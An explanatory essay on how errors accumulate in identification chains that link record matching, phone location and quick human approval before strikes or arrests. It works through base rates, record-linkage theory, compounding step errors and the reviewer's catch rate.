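# How Errors Build Up When Automated Identification, Location Tracking and Quick Human Approval Are Chained

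## What an identification chain is and how its errors are counted

An *identification chain* is a sequence of steps that ends in action against a person or a place, where each step relies on the one before. Armies, police forces and border agencies often use such chains to find and act against people they have never met. Software compares records and produces a name or a score. They treat the location of a phone, a vehicle or a registered address as the location of the person named. A person approves the result, sometimes within seconds, and a strike or an arrest follows.

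Speed is much of the appeal of such a chain. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares how West Point cadets and the general public take advice from algorithms, reports that militaries use AI software to get targeting information to commanders faster, and that the United States has done so in its war against Iran. But an error made at the start of the chain looks like a fact by the time it reaches the approving officer, and a quick approval leaves little time to recheck the earlier steps.

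### The steps, and what can be wrong at each

Armies used identification chains long before they had AI. The American doctrine for joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the pursuit of a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In "find", sensors detect something that may be a target. In "fix", analysts must positively identify it, locate it precisely enough for the weapon, and estimate how long the chance to attack will last. In "track", they keep watching the target. If they lose it, they will probably have to repeat "fix" and perhaps "find".

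Approval happens in the step called "target", after staff have checked the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of protected sites, and estimated the harm to bystanders. According to the doctrine, this work can take a long time, but where one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, the crew may find and fix the target almost at once and go through a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

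NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* sets the standard of proof at "reasonable certainty" that a target is a valid military objective, and it divides positive identification into two components, function and location. These suit a bridge or a radar, which stays in place and is hard to confuse with its neighbour. Identifying a person is harder because four things have to be right: who they are, what role they have, where they are, and when.

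The identity is wrong if the software has merged the records of two people, or has attached one man's calls to another man's name. The role is wrong if the software has the right man but he is only a relative of fighters, or left the group years ago. The place is wrong if his brother is carrying his phone. The time is wrong if he slept at the address last month but is not there now. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a report by the American research organisation CNA, uses the term "misassociation" for a related error, in which sound information about a threat is linked to the wrong location, so each piece of intelligence may be accurate even though the link between them is wrong.

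The human reviewer can let any of these errors through or reject a correct recommendation. NATO's written procedure calls for two accuracy checks before a deliberate (planned) strike. Intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the supporting intelligence, and operations staff then validate the target, which includes assessing the sources' credibility. The value of the second check depends on whether operations staff have evidence that intelligence staff lacked.

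Identification errors do not include bystander deaths. A strike that kills the right man and six of his neighbours involves no misidentification, so a chain could identify people almost perfectly and still lead to many civilian deaths.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that a territory holds 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 are fighters. Software examines everybody. It flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. (The figures are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.)

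| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Not fighters | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the people examined who really are fighters, here 1%. The *detection rate* is the share of fighters whom the software flags, here 9,000 of 10,000, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent people whom it flags, here 9,900 of 990,000, or 1%. The *wrong-flag share* is the share of flagged people who are innocent, here 9,900 of 18,900, or 52%. It comes from a column of the table, while the detection and false-positive rates come from rows.

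The software clears 99 of every 100 innocent people, yet more than half of the people it flags are innocent. This happens without any malfunction. There are 99 innocent people for every fighter, so the 1% of innocent people who are wrongly flagged outnumber the fighters who are correctly flagged.

Statisticians call the share of flags that are wrong the false discovery rate, and it matters in any search for something rare. Statistics Done Wrong's *The p value and the base rate fallacy* calculates it for drug trials. In its example, only ten in a hundred candidate drugs work and the test passes 5% of the useless ones, so 38% of the "significant" results are false. People tend to ignore the base rate even when they are given it, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which examines this neglect in people who take advice from AI, gives the textbook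 case of breast screening. The test finds 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, but at a base rate of 1%, only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer.

The wrong-flag share therefore depends on how common fighters are in the population, as well as on the software. With the same two rates, 9% of the program's flags are wrong when one person in ten is a fighter, and 92% are wrong when one in a thousand is. If an army tested its system in a district where fighters were common and then used it across the whole territory, where they were rarer, the wrong-flag share would rise even though the code had not changed.

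The operators do control the *threshold*, the score above which the system raises a flag. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that the number of mistakes of each kind depends on how well a test discriminates, where the threshold is set, and the base rate. It examined the screening of staff at American nuclear laboratories, where spies are very rare. The Council expected that if the threshold were low enough to catch most spies, hundreds and perhaps thousands of innocent employees would fail the test for each spy found. Raising the threshold enough to spare the innocent would let most of the deceptive employees pass.

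A threshold can also look much stricter than it is. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that watches 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. The chance of an innocent person matching 15 indicators chosen in advance is about one in 30 decillion. But the system accepts *any* 15 of the 1,000, so it flags about one innocent person in 4,400, or about 226 in a city of a million innocent people. The authorities could probably live with 226 false alerts if they were looking for 10,000 people, but if they were looking for ten, the false alerts would far outnumber the correct ones.

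Overall accuracy, which vendors often quote, is close to useless here. The software in the table classifies 98.9% of the population correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would do slightly better, at 99%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova with showing in 2017 that a single equation links the four measures for any classifier. Anyone who knows three can work out the fourth, but an organisation that publishes only one does not give readers enough to work out the others.

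Counting errors this way requires deciding who is a fighter, and armies have some freedom in how they decide. Suppose the army in the example also counts police officers and municipal clerks as fighters, and 5,000 of the 9,900 wrongly flagged people belong to those groups. The wrong-flag share then drops from 52% to 26%, even though the list of names has not changed.

### What "a 10% error rate" can mean

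Suppose the army now announces that its software has an error rate of 10%. It may have checked a sample of flagged people and found that one in ten was innocent, in which case the 10% is a wrong-flag share. At a detection rate of 90%, the software would then make 1,000 wrong flags along with the 9,000 correct ones, and it would flag only about one innocent person in a thousand.

Or it may have tested a group of known civilians and found that the software flagged one in ten, which makes the 10% a false-positive rate. In the same population, the software would then flag 99,000 people wrongly and 9,000 correctly, so about 92% of the flags would be wrong.

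The 10% could also be the share of fighters whom the software misses. The program in the table already has a 10% error rate in that sense, and 52% of its flags are wrong. Or the 10% could be the share of all one million people whom the software puts in the wrong category. That would mean 100,000 mistakes, of which no more than 10,000 could be missed fighters, and at least 91% of the flags would be wrong.

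Real announcements are often this vague. In 2012 the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted an essay on FAST, an American programme meant to detect criminal intent in travellers. The press had reported that FAST had a "70 percent accuracy rate" in field tests. The essay pointed out that this could mean FAST classified 70% of all people correctly, or that it recognised 70% of terrorists. The second figure would not show how many innocent travellers FAST would stop. The 10% error rate that journalists reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza as likely militants, is similarly unclear. To interpret any such figure, one has to know which group of people it is a percentage of and how it was measured.

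### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is a quicker way than the table to get from the base rate to the wrong-flag share. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare two counts directly. The million people include 10,000 fighters and 990,000 others, so the odds that a person picked at random is a fighter are 1 to 99.

The strength of a piece of evidence is the number of times more often it turns up among fighters than among everyone else. (Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio.) For a flag it is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate: 90% over 1%, or 90. The rule is then a single multiplication:

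**odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence = odds after the evidence**

Here 1/99 × 90 is 90/99, or odds of 10 to 11 that a flag is correct. Eleven of every 21 flags are therefore wrong, the same 52% as before.

The rule can also be used to work out how strong the evidence must be. An army that will tolerate one wrong flag in ten needs odds of 9 to 1. Starting from 1 to 99, it needs evidence of strength 891, about ten times as strong as the flag in the example. Rarer targets require much stronger evidence. Schneier also reprinted a calculation about mass surveillance in the United States by Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university. Rudmin supposed that there were 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people, and that the system caught 90% of them while misidentifying only one innocent person in 100,000. Evidence that strong multiplies the odds by 90,000, but the starting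 odds are about 1 to 300,000, so a person the system picked out would have only a 23% chance of being a terrorist.

Human approval is also evidence, and the same rule gives its strength. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects, and the *wrongful-rejection rate* is the share of correct ones they reject. The strength of an approval is the share of correct recommendations the reviewer approves divided by the share of wrong ones they approve. If a reviewer approves everything, both shares are 100%, so the approval has a strength of 1 and does not change the odds given by the software.

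When a second piece of evidence is multiplied in, its strength depends on how often it appears among innocent people *whom the software has already flagged*. These people differ from other innocent people because something about them resembled a fighter, and a second source may well show the same resemblance.

### What evidence there is

Filling in the table for a real army requires knowing how many people its system flagged and how many of them were innocent, and armies seldom publish either number. The evidence therefore comes from the theory of record matching, counts from police and border screening, experiments on human reviewers, testimony from officers, and reconstructions of strikes. Military records mostly begin with a report of dead civilians. CNA (2018) attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. Khan (2021), in *Hidden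 Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, found it in only 4% of cases in the Pentagon's own files on Iraq and Syria, but in 17% of the incidents whose sites *The New York Times* visited. None of these figures is a wrong-flag share, because nobody has counted the correct strikes along with the mistaken ones. The 4% is probably also too low, because an investigator has to learn who the dead were before calling them misidentified, and Khan found only two cases in those files in which military officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, add that their own analysis of the files probably undercounts mistakes, since it covers only cases in which the military accepted that civilians had probably been harmed. Even these records came out only after information requests and lawsuits, and the supply has since shrunk. The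 Pentagon has cut its civilian-protection staff and scrapped a records database, as Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, although Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, thought a partial restoration possible. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths for 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That total leaves out the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, and even a complete count of deaths would not show how many of the dead had been mistaken for fighters.

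## How records are matched to a person, and how wrong matches arise

Like armies, census offices and health researchers match records to people, and some have measured how often they make mistakes. One person's records may show different spellings of the name, or different addresses after a move, and two people's records may agree on every detail. Statisticians call deciding which records refer to the same person or thing *entity resolution*, or record linkage.

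### Scoring a pair of records

In the 1950s Canadian researchers wanted to trace hereditary disease through families, which meant linking each child's birth record to the parents' marriage record. *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues, 1959) describes how a computer did this for 34,138 births and 114,471 marriages in British Columbia. About 10% of the true pairs contained a discrepancy, so requiring exact agreement would have missed those pairs.

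One method of matching records gave more weight to details that fewer couples shared. If both records gave British Columbia as the birthplace of husband and wife, that was weak evidence of a match, because many local couples came from there. If both gave Switzerland for the husband and New Zealand for the wife, they very probably described the same couple.

Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, turned this reasoning into a general theory, which census offices still use. It needs two probabilities for each field, such as the name or the birth year:

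- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to one person. It is below 100% because clerks make typing errors and people move or change their names.
- *u* is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence, when the records belong to two different people.

By Bayes' rule, an agreement on a field multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*. A disagreement multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), which is normally less than 1 and so counts against a match. If the fields are independent of one another, their factors can be multiplied together. In practice, programmers take the logarithm of each factor, called its weight, and add the weights. Newcombe and colleagues used base-2 logarithms, so each extra point doubled the odds and ten points multiplied them by about 1,000. Agreement on a rare name gets a higher weight than agreement on a common one, and a missing field gets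 a weight of zero.

### A worked example

Suppose an army has a list of 1,000 wanted people and a register of 1,000,000 residents that includes all of them. The software compares each wanted person with each resident. That makes a billion pairs, of which 1,000 are true matches, so the odds that a random pair matches are about one to a million. The probabilities below are invented.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Disagreement divides them by |
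|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 20 |
| Birth year | 98% | 2% | 49 | 49 |
| District | 90% | 5% | 18 | 9.5 |

When all three fields agree, the odds that the match is right rise by a factor of 950 × 49 × 18, or about 838,000. This is very strong evidence, but the odds started at one to a million, so they end at about 0.84 to 1, a probability of only 46%.

Counting the pairs gives the same answer. Of the 1,000 true pairs, 838 agree on all three fields. Of the roughly one billion false pairs, one in a million agrees on all three, which makes 1,000. The software therefore finds 1,838 fully matching pairs. Of these, 1,000 link a wanted person to somebody else, an average of one innocent resident for each name on the list.

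A better comparison method, such as a language model that reads both records, might raise the 838,000 figure, but the starting odds would still be one to a million.

If only 200 of the wanted people lived in the territory, the software would find 168 true matches and the same 1,000 false ones, so 86% of its matches would be wrong. Enamorado, Fifield and Imai (2018), in *Supplementary Appendix for the Simulation Studies*, also found a higher share of wrong matches when fewer true matches existed. They merged artificial files of 1,000 and 100,000 records, accepting only pairs that their model rated at least 95% likely to match. In a run where 80% of the people in the small file were also in the large one, about 0.4% of the links were wrong. With an overlap of 20%, 13% were wrong, although the model's estimate was 0.2%.

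The theory does not protect against this, because it limits only the share of false pairs that the software links and the share of true pairs that it rejects. Fellegi and Sunter point out that their proof does not use the starting odds.

### What the clerks are for

Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. The software links any pair of records that scores above the upper one and rejects any pair that scores below the lower one. Clerks examine the pairs in between, called "possible links", by hand. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen limits on the rates of wrong links and wrong rejections, their rule leaves as few possible links as it can. They wanted few because manual work is expensive.

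The clerks receive the pairs that the software could not settle, and they can settle them only with information the software did not have. All 1,838 pairs in the example agree on name, birth year and district, so a clerk who rereads those three fields will learn nothing. Suppose the clerk can also look up the name of each person's father, which agrees in 95% of true pairs and 1% of false ones. Then 796 true matches and 10 false ones remain, and the share of wrong matches falls from 54% to about 1%.

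For doubtful pairs, Newcombe and colleagues also compared the full Christian names on the original registration forms, because the computer had only initials. Winkler writes in *Matching and Record Linkage*, a US Census Bureau guide, that a correct match requires additional information when names or addresses are missing or contradictory. For businesses with similar names, that can mean contacting one of them.

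The 2021 census of England and Wales shows how much work it takes to match records accurately. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) matched the census to a separate survey of the same areas to find out how many people the census had missed. It employed 50 clerks, who could look up a person's other addresses, occupation and household members, and a scan of the paper form if there was one. The clerks reviewed each pair of records twice, and a third time if the first two decisions differed. Expert matchers then rechecked about 15% of the clerks' matches. ONS also used machine learning to suggest candidates for the hardest cases, but left the decision to the clerks. If only the probability model had found a pair, ONS sent it to the clerks even when it had one of the highest scores, because a few of those pairs were wrong too.

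An officer who approves a match using the same name, birth year and district that the software used is much less able to judge it than these clerks. Unlike the clerks, the officer also sees only matches that the software has already accepted.

*Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model* (Block, 2018) includes another option, which is to defer the decision until more information arrives, for example by contacting the people concerned. Block works on Canada's register of voters, and Elections Canada considers this option unrealistic for its own work because time is limited and it would burden voters.

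Setting doubtful pairs aside for review can also help reveal errors in the data. Winkler recalls in *Machine Learning and Record Linkage* that during the 1990 US census, the number of pairs needing review jumped in three regions within a week. Two typists had got around the checks on the year of birth, so the software could not compare ages in their records. If the software had had to accept or reject every pair, nobody would have seen the jump.

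### Coincidences grow with the number of pairs

Murray (2015), in *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering*, multiplies the size of one file by the size of the other to get the number of comparisons, and multiplies the false-positive rate by the number of non-matching pairs to get the expected number of false matches. If the register in the example grows to two million residents and the list stays the same, there are still 838 true matches but now 2,000 false ones. Newcombe and colleagues anticipated this increase and advised anyone working with a larger population to collect more identifying details.

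Searching one file for duplicates is even worse, because a file of a million records contains about 500 billion pairs. The UK Statistics Authority's *Census to census matching strategy 2021* (2022) explains that a fully automatic search for people counted twice in the 2011 census carried a high risk of false positives. Statisticians used a computer to find possible duplicates and had clerks review a sample.

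Names alone are a poor way to tell people apart. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, cite a count of 15,980 publications under the name "J. Lee" in one medical database, where more than two thirds of all authors shared a name with at least one other author. A full date of birth works much better. Block calculates that only 0.01% of unrelated voters on the Canadian register share a typical birth date. If the army in the example had full birth dates that distinguished people this well, its 1,000 false matches would fall to about five.

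Matching people by birth date works only if the recorded dates are real. Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014), in *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, tested a commercial file on Americans in which half of the records had incomplete birth dates and 13% of the birthdays fell on the first of the month. When clerks enter the same placeholder date for everyone whose birthday they don't know, those people all appear to match one another.

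To save time, programmers often compare only records that share something, such as a postcode, which is called blocking. In Winkler's example of two lists of 300,000 businesses, blocking cuts 90 billion comparisons to 30 million. But blocking by postcode misses people who have moved, and blocking does not make the evidence any stronger. If the army compares wanted people only with residents of the same district, the starting odds improve by a factor of 18, but the district can then add nothing to the score. The software still produces the same 838 true matches and 1,000 false ones.

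### Evidence counted twice

A programmer who blocks on district, so that only records from the same district are compared, and then awards points for a matching district counts one fact twice. The same mistake is harder to spot when two different fields carry some of the same information. Fellegi and Sunter assume that among unrelated people, a chance agreement on name is independent of a chance agreement on address. This assumption is false in a region where each village has a few dominant families.

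Suppose that half of the people who share a wanted man's name live in his district, rather than the software's figure of 5%. Agreement on district then multiplies the odds of a correct match by 1.8 instead of 18. There are 10,000 false matches to 838 true ones, so the chance that a match is right is under 8%, while the software still calculates 46%.

Newcombe and colleagues met this problem in British Columbia. They relied on pairs of surnames, the husband's and the wife's, because nearly 80% of the pairs occurred only once in the marriage file. But two East Indian surnames, one passed from mother to daughter and the other from father to son, occurred together in about 100 marriages. They also mention cases of two brothers marrying two sisters.

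Close relatives are hard to tell apart for the same reason. Surname and address are useful for distinguishing strangers, but not two brothers who live together. According to Winkler, most of the pairs sent to clerks in the 1990 US census were people in the same household whose first names and ages were missing.

It is unclear how much harm the independence assumption does in general. Fellegi and Sunter believed their method would still work well as long as the files contained enough identifying information. In 2019 ONS and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, tried several alternatives on census data, including one without the assumption, and ONS kept the standard method. But Enamorado and colleagues found that dropping the assumption helped when few people were in both files. The danger is probably greatest where the records are sparse and most of the people sought are absent,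 which may well be true of an intelligence file.

### Names with many spellings

Arabic names can be spelled many ways in Latin letters. Mohammed, Muhammad and Mohamed, for example, are all common spellings of the same name. Software that requires identical spelling will miss true matches, but letting it accept similar spellings will make it wrongly match more records that belong to different people.

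Newcombe and colleagues used Soundex, which reduces a surname to its first letter and three digits so that similar-sounding names get the same code. Surnames were spelled differently in 4.4% of the pairs they examined, but the codes differed in only 1.6%. Such tools suit the kinds of names they were designed for. Layne and colleagues note that one code in use at the US Census Bureau was designed "to work specifically with American names", and Binette and Steorts recommend the usual measures of spelling distance for "westernized words".

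Loosening the comparison can add far more false matches than true ones. Suppose a looser rule lets the army's software recognise every wanted person's name, but raises the chance of a coincidental match from 0.1% to 0.5%. True matches then increase from 838 to 882, and false ones from 1,000 to 5,000.

### Merged identities

Entity resolution usually links more than two records. If record A matches B, and B matches C, the software may assign all three to one person without comparing A with C. One wrong link in the middle of such a chain is enough to merge two people's records. If ten links are each 98% reliable and fail independently, the chance that all ten are right is 82%.

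The merged record looks more complete than either of the real ones. It has two phones, two addresses and twice as many contacts, and an analyst may mistake the extra detail for corroboration. Something like this seems to have happened before an American airstrike in Takhar, Afghanistan, in 2010.

Block explains that Elections Canada treats a false match as more serious than a missed one because it puts another person's details into a voter's record, and these are hard to remove later. A missed match often corrects itself when a new address arrives.

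Wrong matches can also spread from one file to others. The US Census Bureau gives each person an identification code and uses it to link all the files it has processed this way, so a wrong code in one file can attach a stranger's data from the other files to a person's record. The UK Statistics Authority's *Quality of admin data linkage* (2023) recommends further work on the risks of using common identifiers that were themselves created by linkage.

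The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) keeps a Demographic Index, which groups administrative records into clusters that are each meant to represent one person. *Linking of the 2021 Census to massive linked administrative data* reports that some clusters contained two people, while some people's records were split across two clusters. In its own check of a linkage to this index, ONS says it assessed only errors in the link, not errors inside the index. A census record can therefore be linked correctly to a cluster that combines two people.

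A cautious system shows which matches are uncertain. When one census record matched two survey records, the ONS software sent all three to a clerk instead of merging them. Many systems instead reduce each group of matched records to a single record. Binette and Steorts warn that ignoring uncertainty in the matching makes later analysis overconfident. An officer who opens the merged record will not see that it rests on ten links, each only 98% reliable.

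### Records that are out of date

A correct match can still mislead if the record is out of date. Suppose a ten-year-old list describes a building as a barracks, and a recent map shows a building at the same coordinates. Software correctly matches the two as the same building, but the barracks may since have become a clinic. Or the army may have given up half of the site, while a single record still covers all of it. An outdated record of this general kind appears to have contributed to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

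Fellegi and Sunter's formulas include the chance that two files correctly give different names for the same person because the person changed their name in between. This makes a disagreement count for less as evidence against a match. It doesn't help when the records agree only because both are old, or because one was copied from the other.

Civilian agencies have ways of catching outdated entries. The US Census Bureau, for example, checks for a date of death and drops links to people who have died. Layne and colleagues expected government files to be more accurate than commercial ones, partly because people's benefits often depend on correct details. People on a targeting list usually do not know they are on it, so they cannot report that they have moved or left an armed group.

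### How often real matches are wrong

The figures below are wrong-flag shares, here the share of links that turned out to be wrong.

| Records matched | Wrong links | How the error was found |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian births and marriages (Newcombe and colleagues) | 0.7% | Full names on original forms |
| US census, 1990 (Winkler) | 0.2% | Checks in the field |
| Medicare records, search by address (Layne and colleagues) | 0.005% | Social Security numbers |
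| Commercial data, search by address (Layne and colleagues) | 0.2% | Social Security numbers |
| Commercial data, search by name (Layne and colleagues) | 4.2% | Social Security numbers |
| Commercial data, search by birth date (Layne and colleagues) | 6.6% | Social Security numbers |
| Census of England and Wales, 2021 (ONS) | 0.04% | Clerks' review of a sample |

With good data and plenty of identifying fields, only a few links in 100,000 are wrong. With gaps in the birth dates and no address, the error rate is more than a thousand times higher. Layne and colleagues call their highest figures "deceptive", because in normal use the Bureau would have matched most of these people earlier, by Social Security number or address. But an intelligence analyst often has neither, so the last two searches may be more relevant. Historical records, which are also patchy, give similar results. Abramitzky,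 Boustan and colleagues found in *Automated Linking of Historical Data* that several automated methods kept false positives below 5% on old censuses.

In the British census, 0.65% of the matches made by clerks were wrong, compared with 0.005% of the automatic ones. The clerks received the pairs that the software could not match, and a larger share of these came from areas where the census is hard to carry out, so their higher error rate does not mean that they were worse at the job.

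Each of these measurements needed a way to check which matches were correct. Layne and colleagues took records with verified Social Security numbers, hid the numbers, ran the matching software and compared its matches with the numbers. ONS had reviewers recheck 20,000 automatic matches and 2,000 clerical matches. They found one wrong match among the automatic ones and 13 among the clerical ones.

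Without known answers, statisticians have to estimate the error rate with a model. Block adds up the probability that each accepted match is wrong, so 100 matches that are each 99% likely to be correct should contain about one error, provided those probabilities are accurate. Layne and colleagues tested a more elaborate model, which treats the scores of true and false matches as two overlapping curves, against the errors they had counted. It predicted an error rate of 2.2% for the Medicare name search, where the actual rate was 0.3%, and 1.7% for the commercial birth-date search, where it was 6.6%. *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007), a US Census Bureau paper, concludes that estimating error rates without any known answers is in general "likely impossible". Winkler adds that very few matching projects estimate them at all.

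### What the theory cannot show about intelligence data

Nobody outside the armies knows the values of *m* and *u* for the fields in their files, and the armies may not know them either. Values from elsewhere are a poor substitute because the best values vary by area. Winkler found that they differed even between a city and its suburbs, so the 1990 US census calculated them separately for 457 areas.

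The theory also assumes that errors are accidental. People who expect to be hunted may use false names and change their phones, which lowers *m* for them but not for the ordinary residents around them. An army that loosens its thresholds to find people who do this will wrongly match more of those residents.

The closest published parallel is probably the matching of records to count the dead. Binette and Steorts describe testimony that a United Nations truth commission on El Salvador's civil war collected years after many of the killings. Witnesses reported the same victim more than once, remembered details differently, and for most victims had no identity number to give. Researchers who match such records wrongly will miscount the dead, and an army that makes the same mistake with a list of wanted people may attack the wrong person.

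Even a perfect match settles only who a person is, and not what role they have.

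## How errors combine across the steps of a chain

Matching records is one step of several, and the later steps have errors of their own. When every step is an independent test that can stop the chain, the false-positive rates multiply, and the chain gets safer with each step. Two such tests with false-positive rates of 1% have a combined rate of only 0.01%. When each step instead assumes that the one before was right, the chances of being right multiply, and the chain gets worse. People often say that false-positive rates multiply when they mean this second case.

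The inputs to the worked examples below are illustrative.

### Steps that can stop the chain

The army whose software flagged 9,000 of 10,000 fighters and 9,900 of 990,000 other people buys a second program. The new program uses different evidence but has the same error rates, and the army lists only people whom both programs flag. The second program clears all but 99 of the 9,900 non-fighters. It also clears 900 of the 9,000 fighters, which leaves 8,100. The share of listed people who are not fighters falls from 52% to 1.2%.

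The combined false-positive rate is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, and the combined detection rate is 90% × 90%, or 81%. Radiopaedia's *Sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests* gives radiologists an equivalent rule for a diagnosis that requires two positive tests. Similarly, testing animals in series makes a positive result more trustworthy but misses more sick animals, according to Mississippi State University Extension's *Principles of Diagnostic Testing Series*.

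If the army instead lists everyone whom *either* program flags, it finds 9,900 of the fighters but also lists 19,701 innocent people, so two thirds of its flags are wrong. In a small example from the American Association of Swine Veterinarians, 60 animals tested positive on at least one of two tests for the pig disease PRRS, and 87% of those 60 had the disease. Only 47 tested positive on both.

A human can hold one of the vetoes. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists the possible combinations for a weapon that attacks only if neither its software nor its operator objects. The weapon hits a protected target only when both wrongly judge it to be unprotected, but a mistaken objection from either one spares a legitimate target.

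All this depends on the tests being independent. Ausvet's *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, an online calculator for vets, assumes that each test has the same error rates whatever the other test found. For the army, this means the second program must clear 99% even of the innocent people the first one flagged.

### Steps that assume the last one was right

A system that locates phones does not check whether the owner is a fighter, so it will find a baker's phone as easily as a commander's. A step like this removes none of the earlier errors and adds some of its own.

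The French mathematician Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English edition, 1902), illustrated the effect with a story passed along a chain of twenty witnesses. If each witness is reliable nine times in ten, the chance that the final version is true is less than one in eight. Laplace compared this to looking at an object through panes of glass, where one pane hardly matters but a fairly small number will hide the object.

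Suppose the army's chain produces 10,000 recommendations, each of which names a man as a fighter, links a phone to him and gives a location.

| Step | Chance of being right if the earlier steps were right | New errors | Recommendations still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is a fighter | 90% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| The phone is his | 90% | 900 | 8,100 |
| The location is current | 85% | 1,215 | 6,885 |

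All three steps are right in 69% of cases (90% × 90% × 85%). So 31% of the recommendations are wrong, although no single step is wrong more than 15% of the time.

These errors can harm different people. If the man's role is wrong, the army finds the man it was looking for, but he is not a fighter. If the phone is not his, the army finds a stranger. If the location is out of date, a strike may kill the man's family or the next tenant, or hit an empty house. The 31% is a share of recommendations, so the share of strikes that kill a misidentified person could be lower.

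The share of wrong recommendations depends heavily on the three chances. If each were five percentage points higher, 19% of the recommendations would be wrong, and if each were five points lower, 42% would be.

*Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* (Adams, Kyer and colleagues, 2025) applies the same multiplication to the six steps from "find" to "assess". In its example, three steps each succeed 90% of the time and three each succeed 80% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds only 37% of the time. But the paper models whether a mission succeeds, and a failed step ends the chain, so a crew that loses track of a vehicle does not fire. In the army's chain, a phone linked to the wrong person still gives a position, and the recommendation still goes to the approving officer. Failures in the paper's model are therefore mostly missed targets, while failures in the army's chain can be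 strikes on the wrong people.

### When the error rates come from separate tests

Multiplying the percentages in the table works because each one is conditional on the steps before it. The 90% for phones, for example, applies only to men who really are fighters. Laplace illustrates the rule with three urns, two holding only white balls and one holding only black. The chance of drawing white from any one urn is two thirds. After a white ball is drawn from one urn, the chance of drawing white from another drops to a half, so the chance of drawing two whites is one third. Multiplying two thirds by two thirds would give four ninths, which is too high.

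Different teams may have tested the steps separately. Suppose they report that 10% of all recommendations have the wrong role, 10% have the wrong phone and 15% have an outdated location, but nobody has checked how often these errors occur together. The share with at least one error could then be anywhere from 15%, if every recommendation with a wrong role or phone also has an outdated location, to 35%, if no recommendation has more than one error. If the errors are independent, the share is again 31%, close to the top of the range.

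When an error at any step makes the recommendation wrong, overlapping errors result in fewer wrong recommendations, because several errors fall on the same one instead of spoiling several. Overlap has the opposite effect among steps that can veto a recommendation. An error gets past them only if they all miss it, which happens more often when they tend to miss the same errors.

### Chains that mix the two

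A targeting chain usually contains both sorts of step. The legal check and the officer's approval can stop a strike, while the phone link and the location mostly build on what came before. Which sort a step is depends on what it checks, not on its name. A drone crew that must see the man's face before firing can stop a strike on the wrong address, but a crew that only confirms that there is a house at the given coordinates cannot, because the house will be there whoever lives in it.

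A veto also removes only the errors it tests for. Suppose the army takes its names straight from the first program, so that only 48% are fighters. After the phone and location steps, 36% of the recommendations are correct. Adding the second, independent program raises the share of fighters to almost 99% and the share of correct recommendations to 76%. But the phone and location steps still introduce errors into 23.5% of the recommendations that start with a real fighter. To reduce that share, the army has to check the phone or the location, because further checks of the person's role won't affect it.

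### How much a reviewer removes

The officer who approves or rejects each recommendation acts as a filter. Call the wrong share of the recommendations *e*, the reviewer's catch rate *s* and the wrongful-rejection rate *r*. The reviewer approves a fraction 1 − *s* of the wrong recommendations and 1 − *r* of the correct ones, so the wrong share among the approvals is:

**e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]**

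For the army's chain, *e* is 0.31. The table gives the result for 10,000 recommendations.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones approved | Correct ones approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 3,100 | 6,900 | 31% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly rejects 5% | 1,550 | 6,555 | 19% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly rejects 5% | 310 | 6,555 | 5% |

A reviewer helps only by rejecting wrong recommendations more often than correct ones. A reviewer who rejected a third of recommendations at random would have a catch rate and a wrongful-rejection rate of 33%, and 31% of the approvals would still be wrong. Researchers can measure both rates by giving people cases with known answers, and an army could use the formula to calculate the catch rate needed to meet a given goal.

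Psychologists study such tasks with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses it to describe the monitoring of AI systems, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who correct AI-assisted work. In the standard model, a score called *d′* measures the ability to tell wrong from right:

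**d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful-rejection rate)**

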